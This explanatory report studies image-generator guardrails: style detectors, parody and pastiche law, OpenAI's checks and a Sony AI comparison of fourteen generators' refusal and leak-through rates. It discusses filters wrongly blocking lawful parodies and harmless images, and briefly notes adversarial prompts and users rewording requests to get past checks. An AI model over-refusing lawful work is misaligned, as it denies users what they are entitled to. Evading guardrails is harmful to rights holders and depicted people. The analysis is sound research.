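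Many image embeddings are bad at recognizing style because their training teaches them to ignore it. SSCD, the copy detector described earlier, learned to give recoloured and blurred versions of a picture similar embeddings. Somepalli and colleagues also trained their network, CSD, on altered pictures, but they only flipped, rotated and resized them, which leaves the colours and brushwork intact.

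Rotating a picture of a dog leaves the dog in it, so this step cannot remove the subject. To do that, the researchers searched the captions of 12 million web images for the names of artists, media and movements. After removing near-copies, they had 511,921 pictures with 3,840 style tags. The network then learned to place pictures with the same tag close together, whatever they showed. The training loss works like SSCD's, except that two pictures count as a match if they share a tag. Monet painted both bridges and haystacks, so the network has to match those paintings by what they have in common, which is mostly how he painted them. This works less well for artists who kept to one subject. Antoine Blanchard is known for Paris street scenes, so a network could recognize many of his paintings by the streets.

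### From a picture to a name

To attribute an output *y* to an artist, the researchers average the embeddings of the artist's *n* known works and compare the output with that average. If each embedding *f* has length 1, the score is the output's average similarity to the works:

score = *f*(*y*) · (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) = (1/*n*) Σ cos(*y*, *x*ᵢ)

Somepalli and colleagues inspected generated pictures for 96 artists and suggested that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored low for Greg Rutkowski, an illustrator whose name was popular in prompts. The researchers learned only afterwards that his work had reportedly been left out of that model's training data, which is good evidence that the score measures something real.

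Averaging lowers the scores of imitations of versatile artists. Suppose half of a painter's works are in one style and half in another, and the two styles have a similarity of 0. A perfect imitation of either style would score only 0.5, or 0.71 if the average is rescaled to length 1.

The main test used 80,096 paintings by 1,119 artists from WikiArt, an online art collection. For each of 16,006 paintings, the detector had to find another by the same artist among the remaining 64,090. A random choice would be right about 0.09% of the time. CLIP, in the table, is a general embedding trained on captioned images.

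| Embedding | Closest painting is by the same artist | At least one of the ten closest is |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 36.0% | 62.1% |
| CLIP | 59.4% | 82.9% |
| CSD | 64.6% | 85.7% |

CSD mostly confused artists from the same movement, such as Picasso with Braque, or Monet with Gustave Loiseau and Alfred Sisley, who also painted impressionist landscapes. Thirty untrained volunteers also struggled when asked which of four pictures was by the same artist as a fifth. They outperformed only one of the embeddings tested, SSCD. Ordinary viewers can judge whether a picture shows Mario, but they may be a poor standard for judging style.

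CSD scored much lower on generated pictures. When the prompt was just "A painting in the style of" an artist, the closest real picture had the right tag 24.5% of the time. With prompts from real users, this fell to 5.7%, slightly below CLIP's 6.1%. These figures probably understate CSD's ability, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to imitate many of the artists and web captions often leave out the artist's name.

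### Do artists have distinctive styles?

A style detector can protect an artist only if the artist's work differs recognizably from everyone else's. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Moayeri, Basu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with about 91,000 paintings by 372 artists, each with at least 100 works on WikiArt. A small classifier trained on CLIP embeddings named the right artist for 72.8% of individual paintings it had not seen. It attributed at least half of an artist's unseen paintings to the right person, the paper's threshold for recognizing an artist, for 89.3% of the artists.

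This suggests that most of these artists have a recognizable style, but the 89.3% overstates how well a guardrail would do, because a guardrail usually has to judge one picture at a time. The classifier may have relied on subject matter as well as style. Distinctiveness also depends on the comparison group, so fewer artists would stand out among 10,000 than among 372.

Moayeri and colleagues built a second detector that explains its matches. It tags each painting with concepts from a list of 260, then looks for combinations of tags that few other artists share. It named the right artist 61.6% of the time. One combination it found only in Loiseau's work was "landscape, simple colors, impressionistic", though this also seems to fit much of Monet's work. One combination for the Dutch painter Salomon van Ruysdael was boats, Dutch influences and smooth texture, which includes subject matter as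 well as style. The tags are also debatable, since three people judging whether a tag fitted a painting all agreed only 51% of the time.

The researchers then prompted three generators with the title of each painting and the artist's name. On average, the classifier recognized the intended artist for 20.2% of the 372 artists. It was trained on real paintings, so it may have missed good imitations of the others. For 16 artists, it matched at least three-quarters of the generated pictures to the intended artist. These included van Gogh and Monet, as well as Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka, who were both alive and could lose work to imitations.

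### Newer tests

The 2024 studies used generators that are now old, and researchers have since built harder tests. Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) generated 1.95 million pictures for *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, using prompts that named one or more of 110 artists. The classifier had to identify the named artists from the picture alone. The table shows its accuracy for 100 of the artists, where guessing would score 1%. It was trained on generated pictures in these artists' styles.

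| Generator | CSD, short prompts | CSD, detailed prompts | Classifier, short prompts | Classifier, detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 66.4% | 30.1% | 76.4% | 40.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 61.3% | 32.1% | 65.2% | 40.2% |
| PixArt-Σ | 38.0% | 9.4% | 41.9% | 12.9% |

An artist's style is harder to detect in images made from detailed prompts, partly because the artist's name has less effect on the picture. If a prompt also asks for a hyperrealistic 3D render, the artist's style may hardly show, so a detector that fails to name the artist has not necessarily missed an imitation.

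CSD's results in the table come from comparing each picture with other generated pictures. When Su and colleagues compared each picture with the artists' real works instead, CSD's accuracy on SDXL fell to 31.9% for short prompts and 15.3% for detailed ones. A painter who supplied only her own paintings for comparison would therefore get weaker protection. Training on pictures from several generators also did not help detect styles in pictures from a generator left out of training, so a detector may need new examples whenever a company releases a new model.

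Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MegaStyle* that artists' names are poor style labels, because van Gogh's paintings from a single period can differ noticeably in style. They wrote 170,000 style descriptions with a vision-language model's help, used the image generator Qwen-Image to draw various subjects in each style, and trained a new embedding on the resulting 1.4 million images. On new styles drawn by the same generator, the closest picture in the new embedding had the right style 87.3% of the time, compared with 45.6% for CSD.

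When another generator, FLUX, made images from the same descriptions, the scores fell to 22.7% and 14.2%. The new embedding may have partly learned features specific to Qwen-Image's output, or FLUX may render the same description in several styles. On real artworks the new embedding scored 85% and CSD 70%, but that test had only one query for each of 40 styles, so the gap is six answers, 34 correct against 28.

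Near-perfect results usually come from easier tests. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) reports 100% precision in tracing generated pictures to training pictures of the right style, but the test had only two styles. Four older methods all scored above 97% on the same test, and one of them fell to 63% when there were five styles. Vision-language models showed limited ability to name the painter when *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art* (Fu and Conde, 2025) tested them on nearly 40,000 paintings by 128 artists.

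### Checking a name or checking a picture

Even with a perfect style detector, a service would not know what to block. The detector might recognize van Gogh's style every time, but he died in 1890 and anyone may imitate him. To apply a rule about living artists, a service has to know who the artist is, whether they are alive and perhaps whether they have given permission, and none of this is visible in the picture. *MCID*, the combined detector described earlier, treats a high style score as infringement without checking any of these facts.

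Checking the prompt is much simpler. The service looks for artists' names from a list, which can also record which artists are alive. It doesn't have to tell Monet's style from Sisley's, because the user has named the artist. Su and colleagues found that such prompts are common. In a random sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts, 14.7% named one artist and 10.8% named several.

A list of blocked artists' names misses users who describe the style in words, upload an example, or adapt a model themselves. According to *StyleGuard* (2025), as few as 20 of an artist's works can be enough to teach a generator to imitate them closely. Su and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX often ignored artists' names in prompts, possibly because the developers had filtered the training data. Blocking names in these models would achieve little, although the models might still produce the style from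 a description.

### OpenAI's rule and the Ghibli images

In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a refusal that triggers when a user asks for an image in the style of a living artist. The company said it was taking a conservative approach while it learned how artists used the tool.

Within days, social media filled with photographs that users had restyled to look like the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used one as his profile picture. *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) compared examples from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Midjourney v6.1, and highlighted how closely GPT-4o matched Ghibli's colours and soft contours.

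The rule did not prevent these images because it applied only to individual artists. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, OpenAI blocked artists' names but allowed studio styles so that fans could make creative work. ChatGPT should then have refused a request for the style of Hayao Miyazaki, Ghibli's co-founder, but accepted one for the style of his studio, even though the pictures might have looked the same. ChatGPT also refused some Ghibli requests, citing copyright, which seemed to contradict the policy.

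OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists' styles was not a response to the Ghibli images, although Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, presents it as the end of the trend. OpenAI's document is dated the day of the launch, and Jackson notes that the company had announced the same rule for DALL·E 3 in 2023.

Ghibli-style images also show why searching for copied works is little help with style. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (2025) broke such images down into features such as character design and technique, then matched them to the studio's films. The matches were spread fairly evenly across the films, which fits the idea that the generator had learned a general look, although matching descriptions cannot prove which films it learned from.

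It is unclear whether the 2025 refusal rule still applies in late 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* both describe checks on the prompt and the finished picture, but neither mentions artists' styles.

### Should a service block a style?

Some artists argue that imitation at scale harms them regardless of copyright law. A human may need years to learn a painter's style, while a generator can produce thousands of imitations in a day, each selling for a few cents at most. Moayeri and colleagues share the concern that imitations could flood the market and reduce the value of original work. They suggest that the law may leave style unprotected partly because human imitators never made protection urgent. The argument about harm is strongest for living artists, which supports OpenAI's distinction between living and dead artists. It gives less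 support to the exception for studios, since living people also draw studio films.

Artists' public protests have mostly been about how models are trained rather than whether outputs imitate their styles. Jackson reports that more than 47,500 artists signed a statement in October 2024 condemning training on their work without a licence. Blocking their styles in outputs would not address that objection.

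The opposing view is that limits on style would restrict techniques that all artists use. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, argued more generally that employees of AI companies should not decide what people may create. The detection studies provide more specific support. If Loiseau could claim impressionistic landscapes in simple colours, his claim would cover much of impressionism. *From Imitation to Innovation* (2025) presents a tool that compares a user's pictures with the work of 851 human artists. In its sample report, the user's pictures resemble Hans Hofmann's paintings because both use bright blue, yellow and red. The tool sensibly rates the risk of infringement as low, but a filter with a loose threshold might block the pictures.

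This objection applies much more to checks on pictures than to checks on names. If a service refuses "in the style of Jacek Yerka", users can still ask for a dreamlike landscape painted in fine detail, so no technique is off limits, but the refusal gives Yerka only limited protection. Blocking every picture that scores above 0.8 for his style would protect him better, but it would also block people who wanted something similar and had never heard of him.

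## Can a detector tell parody and pastiche from copying?

An imitation of an artist's style may copy nothing that copyright protects. A parody usually copies protected material openly, but it may still be lawful. Detecting Mario in a political cartoon therefore doesn't establish whether the cartoon is lawful, a harder question that courts decide partly from facts that aren't in the picture.

In everyday use, a parody imitates a work for comic effect, while satire mocks people or society and doesn't have to imitate anything. A caricature exaggerates someone's features. A pastiche openly imitates the style of a work or an artist, often as a tribute. One cartoon can be all four. Legal definitions differ from these and vary by country.

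### Parody and satire in the United States

American courts treat parody as a possible fair use. The leading case is *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew offered to pay for permission to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and released their version even though the publisher refused. It kept the opening bass riff and the first line, then replaced Orbison's romantic lyrics with crude jokes.

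Courts weigh four factors in fair use cases: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original, how much the copier took, and the effect on the original's market. The Supreme Court explained that a parodist has to borrow from a work to comment on it. A satirist with another target could make the point without borrowing, so satire has a weaker claim to fair use and needs a separate justification for copying. The Court first considered whether people could reasonably perceive a parody in the song at issue, and said that its good or bad taste did not matter.

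A parody is not automatically fair use. The parodist may take enough to make the target recognizable, but how much more is reasonable depends on the parody's purpose and on whether it could replace the original. Copyright law recognizes harm when people buy the parody instead of the original, but not when the parody destroys demand for the original by ridiculing it. An advertiser who uses a parody to sell a product gets less leeway than someone who sells the parody itself.

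The justices had the complete lyrics of both songs, but they did not decide whether 2 Live Crew's version was fair use. They sent the case back, partly because neither side had offered evidence on whether that version harmed the market for ordinary rap versions of Orbison's song, which no one could determine from the songs alone.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023) depended on one particular use of a picture. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith had licensed a portrait of the musician Prince to Vanity Fair in 1984 for a single use, and Andy Warhol based a series of works on it. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them, the silkscreen *Orange Prince*, to a magazine publisher for $10,000. The Court held that the purpose of this use weighed against fair use, because the photograph and the silkscreen were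 both portraits that magazines used to illustrate stories about Prince. It gave no opinion on whether Warhol could make, display or sell the originals, so the same picture could be judged differently if a museum displayed it.

Satire of a real person can also lead to a right of publicity claim. California's courts consider whether the artist has added enough to turn the likeness into something new. In 2001 the state's Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with realistic drawings of the Three Stooges, a comedy act. Two years later it ruled for DC Comics, which had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human, half-worm villains. Other states use different tests, but in California a caricature has a better defence than a faithful portrait, even if viewers recognize the person equally well in both.

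### Parody and pastiche in the EU

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Deckmyn and Vrijheidsfonds* (2014) that a parody doesn't have to target the work it copies. The case concerned a calendar that a politician from the Flemish party Vlaams Belang handed out in Ghent. Its cover imitated a 1961 cover of the comic *Suske en Wiske*, on which a character in a white tunic throws coins to a crowd. The new drawing replaced the character with the mayor of Ghent and the crowd with people of colour and people wearing veils.

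The CJEU held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery. The calendar drawing mocked a mayor, not the comic it was based on, so an American court would probably call it satire. Under EU law it could be a parody, but a national court would still have to strike a fair balance between the two sides' interests, considering all the circumstances. The comic's rights holders argued that the drawing was discriminatory. The CJEU said that if it was, they had a legitimate interest in not having their work associated with its message.

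The same court, the CJEU, defined pastiche in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-590/23* (2026). The case concerned a 1997 rap song in which the producer Moses Pelham and his colleagues looped about two seconds of a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk. According to the court, a pastiche evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it, and uses some of its characteristic protected elements to engage in a recognizable artistic or creative dialogue with it. The dialogue can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. Nobody has to prove what the artist intended, as long as someone familiar with the original would recognize the pastiche. Concealed imitation and plagiarism do not qualify. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this definition in September 2026 and found the sample lawful, as Beckmann reports in *Volltext BGH liegt vor* (2026).

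*Pastiche or cliche*, a post on the technology law blog TechnoLlama, suggests that the ruling may have substantial implications for generative AI outputs. A user who puts Mario in a gloomy Dutch still life, contemplating a skull, might have a defence, because anyone who knows the games could recognize how the picture engages with them. There would probably be no defence for a user who types "videogame, plumber" and gets an ordinary Mario, because that picture doesn't recognizably engage with the original.

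Logos come under trademark law, where the CJEU has given political humour less protection. Vlaams Belang presented its immigration policy as the "IKEA-PLAN", illustrated with IKEA's trade marks and figures like those in its assembly instructions. In *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-298/23* (2026), the court held that anyone who invokes freedom of expression to use a well-known mark must also give specific reasons for using it and show that they outweigh the owner's rights and interests. Using the mark's fame only to spread a political message does not appear to meet that standard, though the Belgian court still has to decide. A cartoonist with a sound parody defence under copyright law could therefore still lose a trademark claim over a logo in the background.

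### Filters that must not block lawful uploads

EU law limits automatic filters on services where users share content, such as video platforms. Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive makes these services liable for users' unlawful uploads unless they work to keep out material that rights holders have identified. But under paragraph 7, these efforts must not block lawful uploads, and member states must let users rely on exceptions for caricature, parody and pastiche.

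Poland asked the CJEU to annul the filtering duty, arguing that algorithms would block lawful speech before anyone had seen it. In *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the court accepted that large services have to use automatic tools and that these restrict users' freedom of expression, but it upheld the duty because the directive contains safeguards. A filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would violate freedom of expression. Services also do not have to block an upload if finding it unlawful would require them to independently assess the content and the possible exceptions.

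The court therefore did not expect filters to decide difficult parody cases. It limited automatic blocking to clear cases and put the burden of uncertain ones mainly on rights holders, who can still complain after publication.

Article 17 does not by itself bind a company that only generates pictures for the users who request them. Such a company can refuse a request for a lawful parody, much as a human illustrator can. It also has an incentive to refuse doubtful requests, because a film studio is more likely to sue than a disappointed user.

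### Sorting the facts about one cartoon

Suppose a user asks for "Mario as our finance minister, pocketing coins while the pipes under parliament burst", and the generator draws it with the minister's face under the red cap. The table shows where someone could find the facts relevant to the tests above.

| Fact | In the output | In the prompt | On publication or in other records |
|---|---|---|---|
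| Whom and what it evokes | Mario's costume, the minister's face | Both, if the user names them | A caption may name them |
| Noticeable difference from the original | Yes, by comparison with official pictures | No | No |
| Humour or mockery | Often | Often | A caption can add or change the joke |
| Target of the joke | Partly | Partly | Caption and accompanying article |
| Commercial purpose | Rarely | Sometimes | Where and how the user publishes it |
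| Effect on Nintendo's market | No | No | Evidence about sales and licences |
| Applicable law | No | No | Where the user publishes it |
| Permission | No | No | Licence records |

The target matters most in the United States. As drawn, the cartoon mainly mocks the minister, so it is satire and has the weaker claim. If the user published the same image with a caption pointing out that Mario has collected coins for decades but rarely fixes a pipe, the cartoon would also mock the games, which would strengthen the claim to parody.

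The place of publication matters because copyright exceptions vary between EU member states, as the judges noted in the Poland ruling, quoted in IPPT's *CJEU* (2022). The type of publication may also matter. Wolters Kluwer's *The not-so-optional parody exception* explains that the EU originally let each country choose whether to have a parody exception, and that Article 17 later made the exception mandatory so that uploads would be protected from overblocking. The cartoon may therefore have firmer protection on a video platform than on a printed poster.

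### The limit on judging from the output alone

A detector that sees only the output must treat every use of the same picture alike. Let λ be the share of a picture's uses that would be unlawful. If the detector always allows the picture, it is wrong in a share λ of cases, and if it always blocks the picture, it is wrong in the rest. Its lowest possible error rate on that picture is therefore

min(λ, 1 − λ)

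If 30% of the people who generated the minister cartoon would use it unlawfully, for example to advertise a plumbing business, any detector that sees only the output would be wrong about it at least 30% of the time. More training data or a larger model would not help, because the picture does not show how the person will use it.

In the same formula, λ is close to 0 for a picture of an empty beach and may be close to 1 for an exact copy of a film still, so an output-only detector could do well on both. The limit matters for pictures that have many lawful and many unlawful uses, as political cartoons, fan art and tributes tend to.

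Measuring how much the picture changes does not solve this problem. A copy detector such as SSCD should give the minister cartoon a low similarity score, and a character detector should give it a high one. An ordinary new drawing of Mario on a bicycle would get the same two scores. In *Goldsmith*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a transformative use requires more change than an adaptation, because copyright owners also control adaptations. Neither score measures whether the change has a purpose that justifies the borrowing.

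### Reading the prompt and the output together

A vision-language model that reads both the prompt and the output could do better. Suppose that 25 of every 100 requests for the minister cartoon mention an advertisement or merchandise, and that 20 of those 25 would lead to an unlawful use, as would 10 of the other 75. Blocking only the 25 produces 5 wrongful blocks and 10 misses, for an error rate of 15%, compared with 30% for allowing all 100.

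In the 10 missed cases, the prompt didn't indicate how the user would publish the picture. The gains in the other cases may not last, because users will soon learn to leave out the plumbing business, and some will add "as a parody" to every request. The label proves nothing, since American courts look at what someone does with a work and the EU's test for pastiche depends on what an informed viewer would recognize. The prompt is evidence of a likely use, but users write it knowing that a guardrail may check it.

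Such a model could still settle some cases. If the output contains no recognizable person, character or logo, the question of parody doesn't arise. If the output nearly duplicates an existing work, the model can rule out parody and pastiche because the EU requires a noticeable difference. The user may still have a licence, though. For cases in between, the model can describe what the picture adds, such as the minister's face and the burst pipes, and send that description and the prompt to a person.

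Naming a character in the question made detectors less accurate in He and colleagues' test. A service should therefore identify the character from the picture alone before showing the model the prompt to judge the purpose.

Human review is practical if few pictures need it. The hypothetical service described earlier correctly flagged 950 depictions in a million outputs. If a fifth of them might be parodies and each took ten minutes, reviewers would need about 32 hours. But users expect a picture within seconds, and a reviewer at the generator would still not know where it would appear. A service could instead show the picture with a notice about the character's owner and leave the decision to the platform where the user publishes it, which could use the caption, the account and any advertising as evidence. This approach suits cartoons better than pictures that do harm as soon as anyone shares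 them, such as sexual images of a real person.

### What counts as the right answer?

Most of the detectors described earlier predict whether a picture resembles a character or a work. *CopyJudge* applies a legal test, but only for substantial similarity, which courts consider before fair use. In *Campbell*, nobody disputed that 2 Live Crew's song would infringe without a fair use defence. A model that flagged the song as substantially similar would have been correct, but might still have blocked a lawful parody.

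COMMUNIA, a group that campaigns on copyright policy, says that existing upload filters cannot recognize humour or tell when a match is a parody. Its claim is not an experimental result, and it concerns tools built mainly to match files. Current vision-language models can often explain a joke, but testing whether they can spot jokes would cover only one part of the EU's definition of parody. It also would not show whether a joke is about the work or about something else, a distinction that matters under US law.

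Researchers could ask lawyers to label pictures as fair or unfair uses, but disagreements among judges suggest that such labels would be noisy. In *Campbell*, the trial judge heard the song as a parody of a bland original. The appeal court's majority had trouble finding any criticism in it, though a dissenting judge thought the ridicule was clearly intended. The Supreme Court found the criticism without much difficulty. In the Warhol case, the trial court ruled for the foundation, the appeal court reversed, and the Supreme Court divided seven to two. These disputes reached the Supreme Court because they were hard, so lawyers would presumably agree more often on ordinary pictures. Researchers would still need to measure how often lawyers agree with one another in order to interpret how often a model agrees with them.

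Legal labels can also go out of date. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2026), the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had proposed a definition of pastiche that required an open imitation of style. The rap song might have failed under that definition, because a Hamburg court had found that it did not imitate the style of the Kraftwerk sequence. It passed under the broader definition that the judges adopted. A researcher who had trained a model on the narrower definition would have had to relabel the data.

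### Disputes on YouTube

Disputes over automatic copyright claims provide indirect evidence of how often a correct match leads to a wrongful claim. YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with files supplied by rights holders, who can block a matching video, collect its advertising revenue or track it. Uploaders who believe their use is lawful can dispute the claim. YouTube has reported that uploaders dispute fewer than 1% of claims and win most of those disputes.

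These figures are compatible with very different rates of wrongful claims. Suppose uploaders dispute 0.5% of claims and win 60% of those disputes. Rights holders then give up 0.3% of all claims. If 5% of the undisputed claims were also against lawful videos, the true share of wrongful claims would be about 5.3%, almost 18 times as high. Many uploaders never dispute a claim because they don't know they can, fear a penalty or don't care about the revenue. Those who do dispute are probably more likely than average to be right, so the 60% is weak evidence about the undisputed claims.

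An uploader can win a dispute for reasons other than fair use. The rights holder may have missed the deadline or decided that a small video wasn't worth the trouble. The uploader may have had a licence, or the system may have matched the wrong recording. To learn how often claims involve parody, researchers would need people to watch the videos in a random sample of claims, including undisputed ones.

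### Better recognition, more blocked parodies

A parody works only if people recognize the original. The Supreme Court noted in *Campbell* that parodists achieve this by quoting the original's most distinctive or memorable features, and that taking the heart of a song is not excessive merely because it is the heart. A cartoonist parodying Mario would therefore draw the cap, moustache and overalls, the same features that vision-language models seem to use to recognize him.

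If a service blocks every character it recognizes, a better detector will block more lawful parodies. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 depictions of protected characters are lawful parodies and that the detector recognizes them as often as the rest. Raising its recall from 60% to 95% stops about 330 more of the other depictions, but it also wrongly blocks about 48 parodies instead of 30, and a benchmark for character recognition would count those parodies as successes too.

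Caricatures of real people may currently escape detection more often, if face recognizers fail to match them to their subjects. Some of political cartoonists' freedom would then depend on a weakness that developers are trying to fix.

Under the CJEU's definition, a concealed imitation cannot be a pastiche, but concealment also makes it hard to recognize. The retouchers who get a film star's picture past the software by slightly altering her face have a poor claim to be engaging in an open artistic dialogue. Yet a cartoonist who openly draws the same star to make fun of her latest film is much more likely to be blocked.

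## What do commercial generators block, and what do they let through?

Companies that run image generators rarely publish error rates for their guardrails. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its own checks and an outside comparison by Sony AI researchers. OpenAI counted pictures that broke its rules, while Sony AI counted pictures of recognizable people, characters and logos, whether or not a rule forbade them.

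### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI's *System Card* (April 2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes checks at three points. Before generation, classifiers screen the request and block it if it seems to break OpenAI's policies. A second model, trained to reason about those policies, then checks the text and any images passed to the generator, such as a photograph the user wants to edit. The same model checks the finished image and can withhold it.

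OpenAI says the first check in ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September, is based on language models and covers uploaded pictures together with the requested edits. Checking them together matters for likenesses because a holiday photograph of a neighbour and the instruction "add handcuffs and a police car" may each look harmless alone.

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images and generated 3,112 images. An automated grader judged each one ten times, and its consensus was that 685 broke a policy. OpenAI then calculated how many of the 685 each check would have caught. It repeated the test in thinking mode, where the model reasons and can search the web before generating an image.

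| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke a policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Output check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Request check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| At least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

A second check helps most if it catches what the first one misses. If the two checks' errors were independent, the share of bad images that both missed in standard mode would be

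(1 − 0.873) × (1 − 0.772) = 2.9%

The actual share was 3.9%. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives about 12%, and the actual share was 12.5%. The checks' errors are therefore close to independent, so checking the request helps even when a service has a good output check.

The lower recall in thinking mode does not mean that users see more forbidden pictures. In that mode, the model turns many forbidden requests into acceptable pictures, so fewer bad ones remain, and those are presumably harder to detect. The share of prompts that end with a user seeing a forbidden picture is

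share shown = share that break a policy × share that both checks miss

This is about 0.9% in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. Recall therefore depends partly on the generator, so comparing two companies' detectors by recall could be misleading if one company's generator produces fewer bad pictures.

In September, OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, and reported only the final outcomes. Unsafe images got through on 1.09% of adversarial prompts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. The rate for Images 2.0 was nearly twice its April rate, probably because the prompts or grading had changed, so rates from different system cards are not comparable.

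### What OpenAI's figures leave out

These totals combine sexual images, violence, self-harm and several other policies, so they do not show how well the checks recognize people or protected works. In the September results, OpenAI put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a row called "Other", along with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to trick the safeguards. Unsafe images got through on 1.64% of the prompts in that row with Sunburst and 1.53% with Flare. The percentages fit about 914 prompts, which would mean 15 unsafe images with Sunburst and 14 with Flare. OpenAI does not say how many of those images showed a real person, and the results have no row for copyright or trademarks.

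The test also measures whether OpenAI enforced its policies, not whether it recognized anyone. An ordinary portrait of a film star presumably breaks no policy, so it would count as safe even if every check failed to recognize her. A picture of a regional politician in a compromising scene would also count as safe if neither the grader nor the output check recognized the politician.

Neither card reports how often the checks block harmless images. The September results sort every prompt into three groups: safe image, unsafe image blocked, and unsafe image shown. No group covers harmless images that the checks blocked, so a system that refused every request would score a perfect 0% for unsafe images shown.

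OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports how often the video generator's output checks wrongly block harmless videos. It covers six categories, only one of which specifically concerns likeness. In that category, sexual content that used a person's likeness, the checks blocked 98.4% of unsafe videos and wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless ones. Across all six categories, the rate of wrongful blocking ranged from 0.9% to 5.4%.

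The prompts came from testers who were trying to defeat the safeguards, so the harmless videos were probably closer to breaking the rules than most people's videos. If the likeness figures did hold in ordinary use, and one video in a thousand was an unsafe sexual depiction, only about 4% of the blocks would be correct.

### Fourteen generators compared

In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues, most of whom work at Sony AI, gave 1,809 prompts to eleven commercial generators and three open ones. A third of the prompts named one of 201 celebrities, characters and logos, and the rest described one without naming it. Sony owns films and game characters, so it has an interest in strong guardrails, but the comparison is the broadest available.

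In the table, the refusal rate is the share of prompts for which a service declined to return a picture. The occurrence rate is the share of prompts that produced a picture in which the researchers' detector found a recognizable subject. The last column, calculated from these two rates, gives the share of returned pictures in which the detector found one.

| Generator | Refusal rate | Occurrence rate | Recognizable among returned pictures |
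|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% | 34% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% | 22% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% | 28% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% | 48% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% | 20% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% | 51% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% | 47% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% | 52% |
| Three Stability AI services | 1% | 38–42% | 38–42% |
| Three open generators | 0% | 34–44% | 34–44% |

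All the commercial services refused some prompts but also produced recognizable subjects. Services from the same company had similar refusal rates, which suggests that they share guardrails or follow the same internal policy.

A low refusal rate does not necessarily mean weak guardrails. DALL·E 3 refused only 11% of the prompts but had an occurrence rate of 18%, about the same as the strictest services. Prompt rewriting is the only one of the five safety measures in OpenAI's documentation for DALL·E 3 that mentions intellectual property. If a service changes "Batman" to "a masked man in a dark cape", the user gets a picture instead of a refusal. DALL·E 3 was also one of the older generators, so it may have drawn some characters less accurately.

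Titan, by contrast, refused half of the prompts, but about a third of the pictures it returned had a recognizable subject. The share was the same for the open generator FLUX.1-dev, which refused nothing.

### Names, categories and fame

Titan, Nova Canvas and Gen-4 refused about 80% of the prompts that named a subject. They rarely refused logos, which made up 19% of all prompts, so they must have refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity or character. When a prompt described the subject instead of naming it, they refused only a fifth to a half as often. Across all fourteen generators, Hoag and colleagues found a recognizable subject for about half of the prompts that named one, compared with 27–28% of those that described one.

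Superheroes and villains had the highest refusal rate of any category. Both Amazon services refused more than half of these prompts, and it was the only category in which Imagen 3 and 4 refused more than 5%. The American publishers Marvel and DC own most of the famous superheroes, so a fairly short list of names would cover many of them.

Logos got through most easily. The three strictest services refused only 1–2% of logo prompts, but roughly 30–70% of prompts in the other categories. Developers may be more lenient with logos because ordinary pictures of streets, shops and clothes contain them. DALL·E 3, by contrast, refused 24% of logo prompts, which was higher than its rate for any other category.

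Celebrities had the second-lowest refusal rate but by far the lowest occurrence rate. Descriptions produced a recognizable celebrity only 7–8% of the time, compared with 47–48% for superheroes. A description of an actor's hair and jaw fits thousands of men, while Wonder Woman's costume identifies her. Developers may also have removed celebrities from the training data or altered faces before returning the images.

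The researchers displayed results for four kinds of prompt on all fourteen generators, or 56 attempts per subject. The generators refused 15 of the attempts for Wonder Woman, and the detector recognized her in 40 of the 41 images they produced. They refused 7 for the actor Daniel Craig, and the detector recognized him in 19 of 49 images. They refused 4 for Apple's logo, and the detector recognized it in 34 of 52 images.

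Services refused requests for famous subjects only about 1.2 times as often as requests for less famous ones. Hoag and colleagues had expected services to concentrate on famous subjects, since a company writing a list of names would start with those. Even the less famous subjects were not very obscure, though. The refusal rate was also similar for Eastern and Western subjects.

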